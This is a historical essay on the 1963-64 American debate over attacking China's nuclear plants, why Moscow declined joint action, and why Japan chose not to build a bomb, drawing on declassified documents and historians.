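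Johnson thought the best justification for a raid would be a major Chinese attack on a neighbor, such as a general offensive in Korea, an invasion across the Indian border or an assault on Taiwan. He did not include Chinese support for guerrillas in Southeast Asia, and probably would not have included an attack on the small islands near the Chinese coast. He admitted that the cases he included were the least likely forms of Chinese military action. Even then, Washington could not easily pass off a raid on the nuclear plants as part of the local fighting, because they lay deep in China's interior. He also considered using arms control treaties to build a legal case, but he could not imagine one that would authorize the United States to bomb a country that had not joined it.

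Threatening an attack in advance might make China more careful, but it would also prompt Beijing to put air defenses around the plants. Chinese leaders would take a general warning as proof of permanent American hostility. Johnson thought the United States had a long-term interest in showing them that relations could improve, though few officials in 1964 were planning for better relations with Mao.

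Johnson expected Beijing to call an American attack a racist attempt to keep nonwhite countries militarily inferior forever. China might also strike Taiwan, which would force Washington to either widen the war or let down an ally. He thought the Soviet Union would protest and perhaps make threats, but was very unlikely to retaliate for a conventional attack limited to the plants. A covert raid carried less risk because the Chinese might prefer not to admit it had happened. They might even make superficial repairs so that American photographs could not show whether a reactor still worked.

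Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb was not important enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". But he called covert action the most politically feasible kind of attack, preferably as part of a response to Chinese aggression, and said that its practicality needed more study.

### The decision of 15 September 1964

By September a test looked close. On the 15th Rusk, McGeorge Bundy, McCone and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had lunch at the State Department. McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) describes an argument over sending a U-2 to photograph Lop Nur. Rusk, at least, was no longer thinking about how to prevent the test. He said that the exact date made no difference to him. He knew the test was inevitable, and he could think of no political action he would take if he had the date. McCone was astonished, and said that the United States could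 at least talk to the Soviets and to its allies.

Bundy recorded that the four would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action" now. They agreed that if the United States were fighting China for some other reason, it could consider attacking the nuclear plants. They were also willing to discuss joint steps with Moscow, from a warning against testing to a preventive attack. President Johnson approved the recommendations later that day. Burr, in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, describes the decision as provisional, which fits Bundy's wording. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador but made no progress.

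Lower-ranking officials were still debating an attack. At a planning lunch on 17 September, Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, made the most forceful argument for one in the surviving documents. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy on the National Security Council staff, recorded it in a memo to Bundy. Komer did not mention the decision made two days before the lunch and may not have known about it.

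Rowen agreed that a Chinese bomb would change little at first, but he asked his colleagues to look fifteen years ahead. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb fifteen years before, and its growing power had since reshaped American policy and the defense budget. China was poorer than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, but it might be more adventurous and could have crude intercontinental missiles by 1979. It might also share its nuclear technology more freely than either superpower. India could probably have a bomb within a year. Rowen thought that a limited conventional air attack could destroy the two main plants, delay the program by two to five years and discourage China from rebuilding. Washington could attack openly, wait for a crisis in Southeast Asia, or attack secretly and hope that Beijing kept quiet.

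Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been, and that American nuclear superiority would still deter it. He thought the strongest reason to attack was the danger that a Chinese bomb would encourage other countries to build their own, but he doubted that an attack would stop a country such as Israel, which had its own reasons for wanting one. He also argued that a single strike would only gain time, and that repeating it two or three times would be very difficult. Rostow and Komer worried that if the United States bombed China's plants, Egypt might follow the precedent and bomb Israel's. Rostow also thought that nuclear weapons had made the Soviet Union more cautious and might do the same to China. When others said that Rowen had combined the best case for an American strike with the worst case for Chinese behavior, he cheerfully agreed.

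Neither side knew how close China was to testing a bomb. According to Burr and Richelson, workers at Jiuquan had assembled the test device, including its uranium core, on 19 August to check the design. Bombing Baotou and Lanzhou in mid-September could have interrupted the supply of uranium for later bombs, but it would not have destroyed the device China was about to test.

### The option after the test

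Discussion of an attack continued after the test. On 2 November 1964, the day before the presidential election, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that in the long run China's nuclear weapons were a greater threat than North Vietnam. He thought that if the United States began bombing North Vietnam heavily, the Chinese nuclear plants would be worth attacking too. The test badly shook Chiang Kai-shek, who wanted to strike before China could put its bombs on aircraft or missiles. In late October, after a CIA official had briefed him, he challenged the Americans to give Taiwan the means to do it. Rusk tried to persuade the Nationalists that Beijing would be careful.

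In December George Rathjens, the arms control official who had criticized Johnson's argument from asymmetry, asked for another look at attacking, or at least at raising the idea with Moscow. Rathjens thought that Asian reactions to the test had been stronger than Johnson expected. He also complained that Johnson had ignored how far an attack might discourage other countries from building bombs. That criticism is fair to the April study, which barely discusses this effect. But in a summary that June, Johnson had listed it as an advantage of attacking, because India would lose its immediate reason to build a bomb and Japan might be less tempted to follow. The Gilpatric Committee, a presidential panel on the spread of nuclear weapons, considered recommending an attack but left it out of its January 1965 report.

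That spring Nitze, who had become secretary of the navy, and other navy officials proposed a different target. They suggested sinking a Chinese missile submarine on its first voyage. Naval intelligence believed that China was only a few years from being able to launch missiles from submarines. China might then fire some at the United States and make the attack look Soviet, so that the superpowers would destroy each other. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

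### Did Kennedy mean it?

In August 1967 Walter Judd, a former Republican congressman, said in a radio broadcast that Kennedy's administration had asked Moscow in 1963 to consider jointly destroying China's nuclear research bases. Reuters reported the claim in *China's Nuclear Plants*. Judd would not name his source. In 1988 the historian Gordon Chang presented the first documentary evidence that Kennedy and his advisers had considered using force. In his own history of nuclear decisions, published the same year, McGeorge Bundy dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

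Bundy was wrong about the planning. Burr and Richelson found the Joint Chiefs' reports, the order for an air attack plan and the understanding with Chiang Ching-kuo. They also found that Bundy had been central to the discussions. He passed on Kennedy's instructions and met Chiang and the Soviet ambassador himself. In February 1964 he wrote "I'm for it" on a memo about preventive action, though it is unclear whether he meant an attack or more study of one. His role gave him good reason to remember the discussions as less serious than they were.

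Kennedy's intent is harder to establish. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told an interviewer in August 1964 that Kennedy used to "think out loud" about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out China's few facilities. In July 1963, soon after his envoy Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow for the test ban talks, Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese program or accept American action. Chang, Burr and Richelson read this as an attempt to open the way to joint measures, including military ones if necessary. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, argues that Kennedy had nothing specific in mind and was not really pressing for a strike.

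The documents fit a position between the two. Kennedy wanted the option badly enough to have his government work on it. The order to plan a bombing attack came four days after Harriman reported Khrushchev's refusal, which makes it hard to believe that Kennedy had only diplomacy in mind. Yet when Chiang offered him an actual operation, Kennedy's questions suggested that he expected it to fail. Armed forces also plan many attacks that no president intends to order. Kennedy never had to decide, because he died before either the Chiefs' air plan or Johnson's study reached the White House.

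Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist, puts more weight on what each president already believed. She argues that leaders differ over how dangerous nuclear proliferation is and whether they can deter a particular enemy, and that these beliefs affect whether they consider a preventive attack. This helps explain why Kennedy was alarmed before anyone had given him a careful analysis, while Lyndon Johnson never spoke publicly about taking steps against the program. Her account is difficult to test on this case because Johnson also had a new study to draw on, an election ahead and a growing war in Vietnam. He also did not oppose preventive attack in principle, since he let Bundy raise the idea of a joint one with the Soviets.

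### Why there was no attack

Bundy recorded what the advisers preferred on 15 September but not why, so historians have to infer their reasons. The gaps in intelligence and the short delay an attack would cause to China's nuclear program were central to Robert Johnson's case against attacking, but they were probably not decisive on their own. Rowen accepted much the same estimate of the delay and still wanted to attack, because he placed more value on those years.

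The election gave President Johnson an obvious reason to wait. He was portraying Barry Goldwater as reckless, and bombing China would have ruined his own image as the candidate of peace. Burr and Richelson cannot say how much this influenced him, and they point out that he approved the approach to Moscow in the middle of the campaign. He still did not attack after winning by a landslide on 3 November, so the election can explain why he waited during the campaign better than why he never attacked.

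The lack of a Soviet partner mattered more. The Joint Chiefs had said in 1963 that Moscow's attitude might decide whether an attack led to a wider war, and Robert Johnson thought Soviet agreement very unlikely. Burr and Richelson say that the Soviet ambassador's response on 25 September 1964 effectively settled the argument. It did end any hope of a joint attack, but the president had already turned down an unprovoked American attack ten days earlier, while his advisers still hoped that Moscow might cooperate.

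A milder view of the threat also made it easier to do nothing. The title of The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson's study too much credit. There is no sign that the president read the April study, and the copy in his library is unmarked. On 1 May he did receive a short summary of Robert Johnson's thinking, which advised against military action except possibly in response to major Chinese aggression. The September decision took nearly the same position. Burr says only that the study "may have been influential", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

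The best-supported explanation for why the United States did not attack is that President Johnson did not want a war with China, which fits his actions before and after the election. In 1965, as he sent more troops to Vietnam and expanded the bombing of the North, he deliberately avoided steps that might bring China into the war, and he turned down Chiang Kai-shek's proposals for operations on the mainland. Although McNamara had seen the Vietnam War as a possible occasion to destroy China's nuclear plants, the war gave Johnson a reason not to attack them.

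## Why did Moscow refuse to act with Washington?

Kennedy first raised the danger of a nuclear China with Khrushchev at their June 1961 summit in Vienna, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials kept raising it with Soviet leaders and diplomats over the next three years. They had some reason to hope for a better answer, since Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese program and by August 1962 was responding well to American proposals for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

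### A shared fear of more nuclear states

Both superpowers wanted to limit the number of nuclear states, but Washington worried most about China and Moscow about West Germany. The State Department intelligence report *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963) noted that Moscow admitted only one danger in a Chinese bomb, which was that it might lead to more nuclear weapons in the West, especially in West German hands.

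Hughes also found signs that Moscow disliked the idea of a Chinese bomb even before its quarrel with Beijing. On 20 September 1957, less than a month before it promised China a teaching model of a bomb, the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that nuclear powers not place their weapons at the disposal of other states. Hughes found the two policies hard to reconcile. His best guess was that Moscow expected a little aid to persuade China to accept such an agreement.

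Between September 1962 and June 1963, Beijing sent Moscow three protests against Soviet talks with Washington. The Chinese said they could not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty that took away their right to resist American nuclear threats.

In January 1963 Harriman, who would later be Kennedy's envoy to the test ban talks, wrote to Kennedy proposing an understanding with Moscow to hold back both Germany and China through test ban and nonproliferation agreements. Harriman himself disliked the idea of a German bomb, and conversations with Soviet diplomats had persuaded him that they saw a test ban as something to use against China. Once the superpowers agreed, he wrote, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy the plants.

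### The approaches of 1963

On 17 May 1963 McGeorge Bundy had lunch with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and suggested a "private and serious exchange of views" about the Chinese program. Dobrynin would not discuss it and talked instead about the multilateral force (MLF), a proposed NATO missile fleet that would have given West Germany a share in nuclear decisions. He said the plan made it harder for his government to deal with China's ambitions. Bundy answered that the MLF would tie West Germany more closely to NATO and discourage it from anything adventurous.

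In June, Arthur Barber, one of Paul Nitze's assistants at the Pentagon, wrote a paper called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability". According to Burr and Richelson, he proposed joint steps that began with political persuasion led by Moscow and ended with American and Soviet air strikes on a "minimum complex" of Chinese installations. Barber believed that Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the MLF.

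Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the MLF as part of a nonproliferation agreement, and he raised the possibility at a meeting a few weeks before Harriman left for Moscow. Bundy called it a "bargaining point". Rusk objected that it involved the allies too deeply, and Kennedy did not press him. At a White House meeting on the test ban talks on 21 June, someone brought up an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants. The phrase comes from Glenn Seaborg's diary, and Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) shows that the State Department's published version omits the passage. Later that month the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to Kennedy sending the Chinese a joint note with the Russians.

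Harriman reached Moscow on 14 July. The next day Kennedy instructed him to sound out Khrushchev and to stress that even a small Chinese force "could be very dangerous to us all". Moscow could help either by acting itself or simply by consenting to American action.

By 18 July Harriman had raised China with both Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without success. He told Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had used the spread of nuclear weapons to "hammer away at China", but the Soviets kept dismissing the subject. He now wanted to play it down because, if he pursued it, they would probably bring up the MLF and American nuclear weapons in Europe, and he would have to retreat.

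Khrushchev gave his fullest answer on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialed the test ban treaty. He rejected Harriman's argument that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union, and played down the quarrel with Beijing. He said the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had the bomb, because whoever lacked nuclear weapons "was the one who shouted the loudest". His mood was not hostile, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that he called Kennedy's speech of 10 June, which had announced the talks, the best by any president since Roosevelt.

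That autumn Gromyko showed that Moscow was prepared to put political pressure on China. On 10 October he told Kennedy that a nonproliferation agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". Kennedy asked when China would have the bomb. Gromyko said he did not know and claimed, falsely, that the Soviet Union "did not give anything to the Chinese".

### The approach of September 1964

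By September 1964 American officials were divided about what Moscow would do if the United States attacked China's nuclear facilities. At the planning lunch on the 17th, Henry Rowen predicted that the Soviets would approve in private but might have to protest in public, and thought Washington might win them over in advance. Walt Rostow did not expect Khrushchev to be ready to join in isolating China "for quite a while yet". Harriman wanted serious talks with Moscow right after the presidential election.

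Khrushchev gave Bundy some encouragement on the 15th, when he answered Mao's complaints about the Soviet border by threatening to defend it with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Ten days later, without waiting for the election, Bundy had another long lunch with Dobrynin. According to Bundy's own record, he argued that a Chinese bomb would be "real dissemination" and that the MLF was not dissemination at all. He offered private talks on what to do.

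Dobrynin gave no direct reply, but he made it clear that his government already took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted. He said that it had no importance against either superpower and that its psychological effect in Asia did not matter to Moscow. He spoke freely about the depth of the split with Beijing and blamed it on Mao's megalomania. But he was sure that the two countries would reconcile in the long run, and he gently reminded Bundy that the Sino-Soviet alliance treaty was still in force.

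Rusk was supposed to approach Dobrynin as well. His calendar shows two appointments with the ambassador in the second half of September, but no American record of a talk about China has survived. They did discuss the bomb on 20 October, four days after the test. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964), Dobrynin said that China would need some time to become a nuclear power, and suggested extending the test ban to all environments. Rusk replied that the United States would need adequate verification, and they got no further.

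### The multilateral force

Soviet diplomats most readily cited the MLF as the obstacle. On 8 April 1963 Moscow warned Washington that if the Western powers spread nuclear arms, it would take its own measures to protect "its friends and allies". In private, Soviet officials explicitly threatened to spread nuclear missiles within the communist bloc. Yet Moscow was telling Beijing that it could not share the bomb because the West would respond by arming West Germany. Hughes called this a double-edged game.

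In August 1963 the Soviet government declared that it could not oppose the nuclear arming of West Germany while supplying China with nuclear weapons. After that, it could hardly accept an arrangement that gave West Germany a share in a nuclear force, because it would have been treating its own ally worse than its former enemy.

Washington was no more willing than Moscow to change its position. Rusk needled Gromyko that autumn by saying that the Soviet Union had slept with China and could not protest if the Americans held hands with "Miss Germany". Burr explains that Rusk and Lyndon Johnson later gave the Multilateral Force (MLF) priority over a nonproliferation treaty because they thought the force would keep West Germany from building its own bomb.

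In his 1964 interview William Foster also recalled that Kennedy had been ready to give up the MLF to get Soviet help against China, including physical action if necessary. Nobody made Moscow that offer, so it is impossible to know what it would have achieved. It might well have brought a nonproliferation agreement closer, but it is much less likely to have led to an air strike. As the Americans recorded them, Khrushchev's answer in July 1963 and Dobrynin's in September 1964 both said, in effect, that the Chinese bomb was not worth worrying about.

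### France's refusal of the test ban

Khrushchev at first wanted France among the original signatories of the test ban. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations, he gave this up once Harriman agreed that it was important for France to join later.

Harriman came to think that France mattered so much to Khrushchev because of China. He suggested in the telegram of 18 July that Khrushchev wanted nearly every country to sign, so that China would stand alone against a treaty that was popular in the developing world. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had said much the same to him. He wanted to bring in "all 130 countries" and expected the poorer ones, particularly in Africa, to put great pressure on Beijing. Harriman still considered the theory too uncertain to affect his tactics.

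If he was right, French refusal spoiled the plan, because China could point to a Western power doing the same thing. The Americans also linked France and China. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* cites an instruction of 23 July for Harriman to say that if the Soviets planned a statement about France, Washington would have to make a similar one about China.

Burr and Richelson conclude that Khrushchev could not agree to isolate Beijing while France refused to sign the treaty. This explains why the treaty was of little use against China, but not why he refused secret action, which would not have required France's signature.

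### Khrushchev's standing among communist parties

While Harriman was negotiating in Moscow, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was also there for talks meant to settle the ideological quarrel between the Chinese and Soviet Communist parties. The talks were bitter and the Chinese broke them off, possibly because of Harriman's presence. Burr and Richelson, drawing here on the historian Vladislav Zubok's study of Deng's dealings with the Russians, add that the quarrel dismayed some Soviet leaders. They think Khrushchev would have found it politically impossible to discuss action against another socialist country, however wayward.

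Beijing was already looking for evidence that Moscow and Washington were plotting against it. On 22 July its news agency accused the United States of going "all out to woo Soviet co-operation" in keeping China from becoming a nuclear power, according to a report carried by the N.Z. Press Association. In August the Chinese government said that Moscow had "ganged up with the imperialist bandits", although Moscow had only signed a test ban. If word had leaked that Khrushchev was discussing an attack on China with an American envoy, the Chinese could have used it against him in every communist party in the world.

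Khrushchev also had reason to keep a future reconciliation with China possible. Hughes thought Khrushchev probably expected Chinese extremism to pass, perhaps when Mao died or lost power, and that giving up this hope would be like giving up his communist faith. A Soviet role in bombing Chinese factories would have made it very hard for Mao's successors to mend the alliance.

### Whose problem was the Chinese bomb?

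Soviet leaders said repeatedly that a Chinese bomb would not threaten them. In July 1963 Khrushchev told a Western statesman that a Chinese test would leave the balance of forces unchanged, because exploding one bomb was very different from producing an arsenal. He thought only the United States and the Soviet Union had the economic strength to produce one, and he doubted that China would test within a year or two. At one point he said that a Chinese force would take some of the burden off the Soviet Union, since China's weapons would be aimed at the imperialists.

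Hughes thought this last remark was probably bombast. He noticed that Khrushchev became evasive when asked whether China might aim its weapons at the Soviet Union, and thought Soviet leaders might secretly dread the prospect. Most of the evidence about Soviet motives comes from Americans and other Westerners who wrote down what they were told, and Khrushchev had little reason to show them that he was afraid of an ally. Even if he was not sincere about everything, he could still have believed that the danger was years away. He also suggested an easier remedy, that the United States leave Taiwan, recognize Beijing and let it into the United Nations before China had nuclear weapons.

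Moscow had already withdrawn its specialists and nearly stopped military aid, so it had few easy measures left. Hughes thought its main remaining option was an economic boycott, including oil. But trade had fallen so low that a boycott would do China little harm and might bring the Soviet Union more blame than it was worth. He expected Moscow to consider force only if China became so aggressive and its weapons so advanced that they threatened the Soviet Union itself. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, Moscow itself raised the idea of an attack.

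### Why a shared interest was not enough

An example with invented numbers shows how two governments can both want a third restrained and still do nothing. Washington and Moscow can each make an effort to hold back the Chinese program. Each effort gives both governments 3 points, because both benefit when China slows down, but the government that makes it loses 5 points in blame and risk of war. The first number in each cell is Washington's result and the second is Moscow's.

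| Illustration only | Moscow acts | Moscow stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Washington acts | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Washington stays out | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both act, each gains 6 points and loses 5, so both end up 1 point better off than if neither acts. But Washington does better by staying out whatever Moscow does. If Moscow acts, Washington gets 3 points by staying out and only 1 by helping. If Moscow stays out, Washington gets 0 by staying out too and loses 2 by acting alone. Moscow faces the same payoffs, so neither acts.

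Governments in this position can solve the problem by agreeing that neither will act unless both do. Barber's joint air strikes would have worked in roughly this way. Khrushchev would not even discuss joint action, which suggests that Moscow stood to gain less from it than Washington did. Suppose each government's effort is worth only 2 points to Moscow, because it thinks China will aim its bomb at somebody else. Moscow then gains 4 points from joint action but loses 5 by taking part, so it will refuse however much it trusts Washington.

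Washington could try to make up the difference by dropping the MLF. If that were worth 2 points to Moscow, joint action would leave Moscow 1 point ahead. But Washington gains only 1 point from joint action, so the trade makes sense only if it loses less than 1 point by giving up the MLF. Kennedy was prepared to consider the trade, but Rusk thought it would do too much damage to the alliance.

Moscow does best in the table when Washington acts alone, and Kennedy had also asked whether Khrushchev would accept an American attack. The table does not explain why Khrushchev did not take the offer. The most likely reason is that even consent would have meant letting the United States bomb a country he was bound by treaty to defend, and trusting the Americans to keep his part in it secret.

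Some of the State Department's experts on the Soviet Union doubted that Washington should want Moscow's help. In a paper of October 1963 they argued, solely on balance-of-power grounds, that a small Chinese force "could interpose something of a deterrent to Soviet military pressure" without threatening the United States. Khrushchev had boasted that the Chinese bomb would be a burden on Washington, but these experts thought it could burden Moscow instead. The argument appealed to Marshall Green, an influential China specialist in the department, but Burr and Richelson could not tell whether it influenced anyone else.

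## Did China's neighbors build bombs in answer?

After the test of October 1964, American officials expected some of China's neighbors to want bombs too. President Johnson warned that China's example "tempts other states to equal folly". Time magazine counted a dozen or more countries, including India and Japan, with reactors that could make bomb material. It cited an Atomic Energy Commission estimate that $50 million would pay for enough plutonium production to make one crude weapon a year.

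A week after the explosion, a State Department official reviewed reactions in East Asia and found "no panic" except in Taiwan, according to Burr. This was little evidence of whether China's neighbors would build bombs, since even a country with good reactors and physicists would need years to do so. Over the next few decades, Japan studied building a bomb but did not build one, India exploded a nuclear device, and Taiwan began a secret program that the United States forced it to shut down.

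### Japan before the test

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and set off a national movement against nuclear weapons. Japanese law limited atomic energy to peaceful uses. Japan relied for its defense on a security treaty with the United States, but the treaty was so unpopular that protests over its revision brought down a prime minister in 1960.

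His successor, Hayato Ikeda, talked in public about economic growth and avoided military questions, but *Reselecting Nuclear Policy* (Sakamoto, 2017) shows that he was more open in private. In November 1961 Ikeda told Rusk that a minority, including members of his cabinet, thought Japan needed nuclear weapons. Rusk replied that the United States opposed any new nuclear powers. Ikeda then said he had been thinking less about Japan making nuclear weapons than about the case for having them in Japan.

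Other Japanese went further. In June 1962 Shinsaku Hogen, a senior diplomat, told American embassy staff that he personally thought Japan should eventually acquire its own nuclear weapons, partly because of China's program. A month later Shigeru Yoshida, a former prime minister and Ikeda's mentor, said in a speech that Japan should be ready to acquire them when the time came. Ikeda publicly disagreed.

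Japan joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, but its diplomats first checked that the treaty would leave a Japanese bomb possible. They noted that it did not cover making or storing weapons and that members could withdraw. Morio Aoki, the ambassador in Geneva, wanted to sign quickly so that nobody would suspect Japan of trying to become "the second France". He added that Japan could withdraw if China went ahead with its program. Some Japanese officials were keeping the option open before China tested a bomb, although two of them, Aoki and Hogen, already had the Chinese program in mind.

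Ikeda did not expect a Chinese bomb soon. On 28 January 1964 he told Rusk that Beijing "still has a long way" to go, according to documents reported by The Japan Times. Rusk said a test within one or two years would not surprise him. Ikeda added that one or two Chinese devices would worry him less than the Soviet nuclear arms thought to be on nearby Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands. The test came during the Tokyo Olympics. *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi 2018) quotes Ikeda as saying it was "not a big deal" militarily and that the problem was its political and psychological influence in Asia.

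### Sato and the American guarantee

Ikeda had throat cancer, and Eisaku Sato succeeded him on 9 November 1964. On 29 December Sato met alone for an hour with the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer. He said that if the other fellow had nuclear weapons, it was "only common sense to have them oneself". He had found that they cost much less than people assumed, and he thought Japanese science and industry could produce them. He said the public was not ready and would have to be educated, but he found the younger generation encouraging. Reischauer cabled Washington that he saw "grave dangers" in these views and that Sato needed more guidance than Ikeda had needed.

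Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, had already argued against a Japanese bomb in a paper dated 2 December. He wrote it for the Cabinet Research Office, a small intelligence agency that commissioned at least seventeen reports on nuclear policy between 1963 and 1970. The office sent copies to the prime minister's office, among others. Wakaizumi accepted part of the case for a bomb, because the Japanese would have grounds to doubt the American promise once China had hydrogen bombs and rockets. But he thought Japan could not afford the large force, able to survive an attack, that it would need to stand up to both China and the Soviet Union. Public feeling and the law were also against a bomb, and Washington would object. He advised the government to get a firmer American nuclear commitment and to keep Japanese science and industry ahead of China's in case a bomb became unavoidable.

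Kishi finds it hard to believe that the paper did not influence Sato. If Sato had read it by the time he saw Reischauer, he had not accepted its argument about cost. He may also have been bargaining, since an ambassador who heard that Japan might want a bomb would probably urge his president to reassure Japan. But Reischauer took the remarks as Sato's real opinion.

Sato met Johnson in Washington on 12 January 1965. Johnson told him that Japan could depend fully on the United States for defense in the Pacific, and that otherwise Japan would be creating its own defense systems. He answered the request for nuclear protection with "You have my assurance", according to The Japan Times' *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (2008). Sato told McNamara that Japan was technically able to build nuclear weapons but had no interest in having them.

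Sato also asked the United States to retaliate immediately with nuclear weapons if war broke out between Japan and China, and suggested that it could do so from the sea, according to The Japan Times' *Sato wanted U.S. ready to nuke China*. Because China could not yet deliver a bomb, this would in practice have meant using nuclear weapons first. McNamara saw no technical problem with firing from the sea. Sato wanted this protection without a public argument about the weapons, and UPI (2008) reports that he urged the Americans to be careful in what they said about bringing nuclear arms into Japan.

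### The studies of a Japanese bomb

On 8 March 1967 the political scientist Teiji Yabe and the defense expert Kiichi Saeki briefed Sato on nuclear policy. A report that Kishi believes they gave Sato predicted that China would have missiles that could hit its neighbors within two or three years, but called the overall effect on the strategic situation in the Far East "minimal". It advised Japan to rely on the American deterrent, seek a part in discussions about how the United States deployed its nuclear forces, and prepare for the possibility of letting American weapons in. It warned that a Japanese bomb might look like distrust of Washington and undermine the security treaty. Saeki and others also drafted a paper advising Sato to support a nonproliferation treaty but reserve the right to build nuclear weapons later, according to a document published by the National Security Archive, a research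 group in Washington.

The most thorough study began in January 1968, when three scholars and a journalist started meeting about once a month for the Cabinet Research Office. The nuclear chemist Hidetake Kakihana was the main author of the first part, on whether Japan could build a nuclear force. Japan could not enrich uranium, so it would need plutonium. About 100 kilograms a year might accumulate in the used fuel of the reactors at Tokai, but these were under international inspection, and Japan had no plant to separate the plutonium. The group estimated that a usable bomb would take six years and at least four tests. A missile guidance system would probably take eight years or more, because Japan had so few engineers in the field, but making a handful of plutonium bombs would be relatively easy.

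The group estimated that a modest force would cost 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years, and a small, advanced one 201.6 billion. At the exchange rate of the time, 360 yen to the dollar, these sums were $170 million and $560 million. Japan's defense budget in 1968 was about 420 billion yen, so the advanced force would have increased it by nearly half. But Japan was spending less than 1 percent of its national output on defense, and its economy was growing by about 10 percent a year, so a government that badly wanted the force could have paid for it.

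Michio Royama, a scholar of international politics, was the main author of the second part, finished in January 1970. He argued that a bomb would not make Japan safer. Half of Japan's population and its main industries were crowded into the Tokaido region, the coastal belt that includes Tokyo and Osaka. Japan could not withstand even one hydrogen bomb there, while China's population was much more spread out. George Rathjens had made a similar point about American cities in 1964, but Japan was far more exposed.

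Royama also rejected the comparison with France, which had built a bomb because it doubted the American guarantee. Japan faced nuclear threats from both China and the Soviet Union, whereas France faced only the Soviet one. A Japanese bomb would alarm China and make both superpowers suspicious. Stable deterrence required a way for enemies to communicate, such as the hotline of 1963, but Japan had no diplomatic relations with Beijing and an unresolved territorial dispute with Moscow.

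In 1994 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* revealed the study, and many people took it for secret government research on a bomb. Kishi disputes this. Royama had published the second part in a book in 1970 with few changes, and the Cabinet Research Office had printed a version in its own journal. Kishi thinks the office wanted to persuade the public to support a non-nuclear policy. If so, the study is weaker evidence of why Japan did not build a bomb, because its authors may have been defending a choice that Sato had already made. Royama, however, recalled that the office had held the report back because it could not predict whether the conclusions would favor a bomb.

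### The Three Non-Nuclear Principles and Okinawa

In December 1967 Sato told parliament that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them into the country. These became the Three Non-Nuclear Principles. He was then trying to recover Okinawa, which the United States had governed since 1945 and where it kept nuclear weapons. The opposition suspected him of using the negotiations to let them into the rest of Japan. In January 1968 he presented the principles as part of a policy that also relied on the American nuclear deterrent.

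A year later Sato told the departing American ambassador, Alexis Johnson, that the principles were "nonsense", according to The Japan Times' *Peace Prize winner Sato called nonnuclear policy nonsense* (2000). His government was already not fully enforcing the third principle. American warships regularly brought nuclear weapons into Japanese ports, and Reischauer caused a commotion when he admitted it in 1981, according to History News Network's *Could Japan Ever Become a Nuclear Weapons State?*

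In November 1969 Sato and President Richard Nixon announced that Okinawa would return to Japan in 1972, after the Americans had removed their nuclear weapons. The two leaders also signed a secret minute that allowed the United States to bring such weapons back in an emergency. Wakaizumi had been Sato's secret emissary in the negotiations. The Foreign Ministry denied that the document existed, but Sato's family had kept it. *Document on secret Japan-U.S. nuclear pact kept by ex-PM Sato's family* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2009) reports his son's disclosure. In 2010 a panel of scholars appointed by the foreign minister doubted that the minute had bound later governments, since Sato had apparently never told his successors about it.

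Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. In between, it negotiated for inspection terms as good as those of the western European countries, and some conservatives in the ruling party resisted giving up the nuclear option for good. In early 1968, Hughes had written in *Intelligence Note From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* that the treaty threatened Japan with permanent second-class status, and that Japan would probably sign while keeping its long-range options.

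Sato, by then out of office, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974 and urged ratification in his address. He had also wanted to propose that the five nuclear powers renounce first use, but Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, talked him out of it, according to Rodman in *Sato's Nobel Speech*. Such a pledge would have ruled out, at least in response to a conventional attack, the kind of American response he had asked McNamara for in 1965.

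### What kept Japan from building a bomb?

Cost is the weakest explanation for Japan's decision not to build a bomb. Sato thought nuclear weapons were cheap, and the 1968 cost estimates were within Japan's means. Wakaizumi had called a Japanese nuclear force financially impossible, but he meant one that could face China and the Soviet Union without American help.

Public opinion was a much stronger constraint. In a December 1967 poll, 60 percent of Japanese opposed having nuclear arms and 14 percent favored it. Hughes found no responsible Japanese leader willing to advocate a change openly. Sato thought the principles were nonsense but never withdrew them. The public also disliked having American nuclear weapons on Japanese soil, but Japanese governments got around that opposition through secrecy. Leaders convinced that Japan needed a bomb might therefore have at least prepared to build one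 despite public opinion.

The American guarantee gave them less reason to be convinced. Wakaizumi, Yabe and Saeki all based their advice on it. Hughes reported that Japan was content to rely on the American deterrent, perhaps with missile defenses added, and thought its choice would depend largely on whether American protection stayed credible. The timing also fits, since Sato called a bomb common sense in December 1964 and said in Washington two weeks later that he had no interest in one. But he may never have been serious, and the United States was already bound by treaty to defend Japan. Royama's study also suggests that some Japanese experts would have opposed a bomb even if the guarantee weakened, because the country was so vulnerable.

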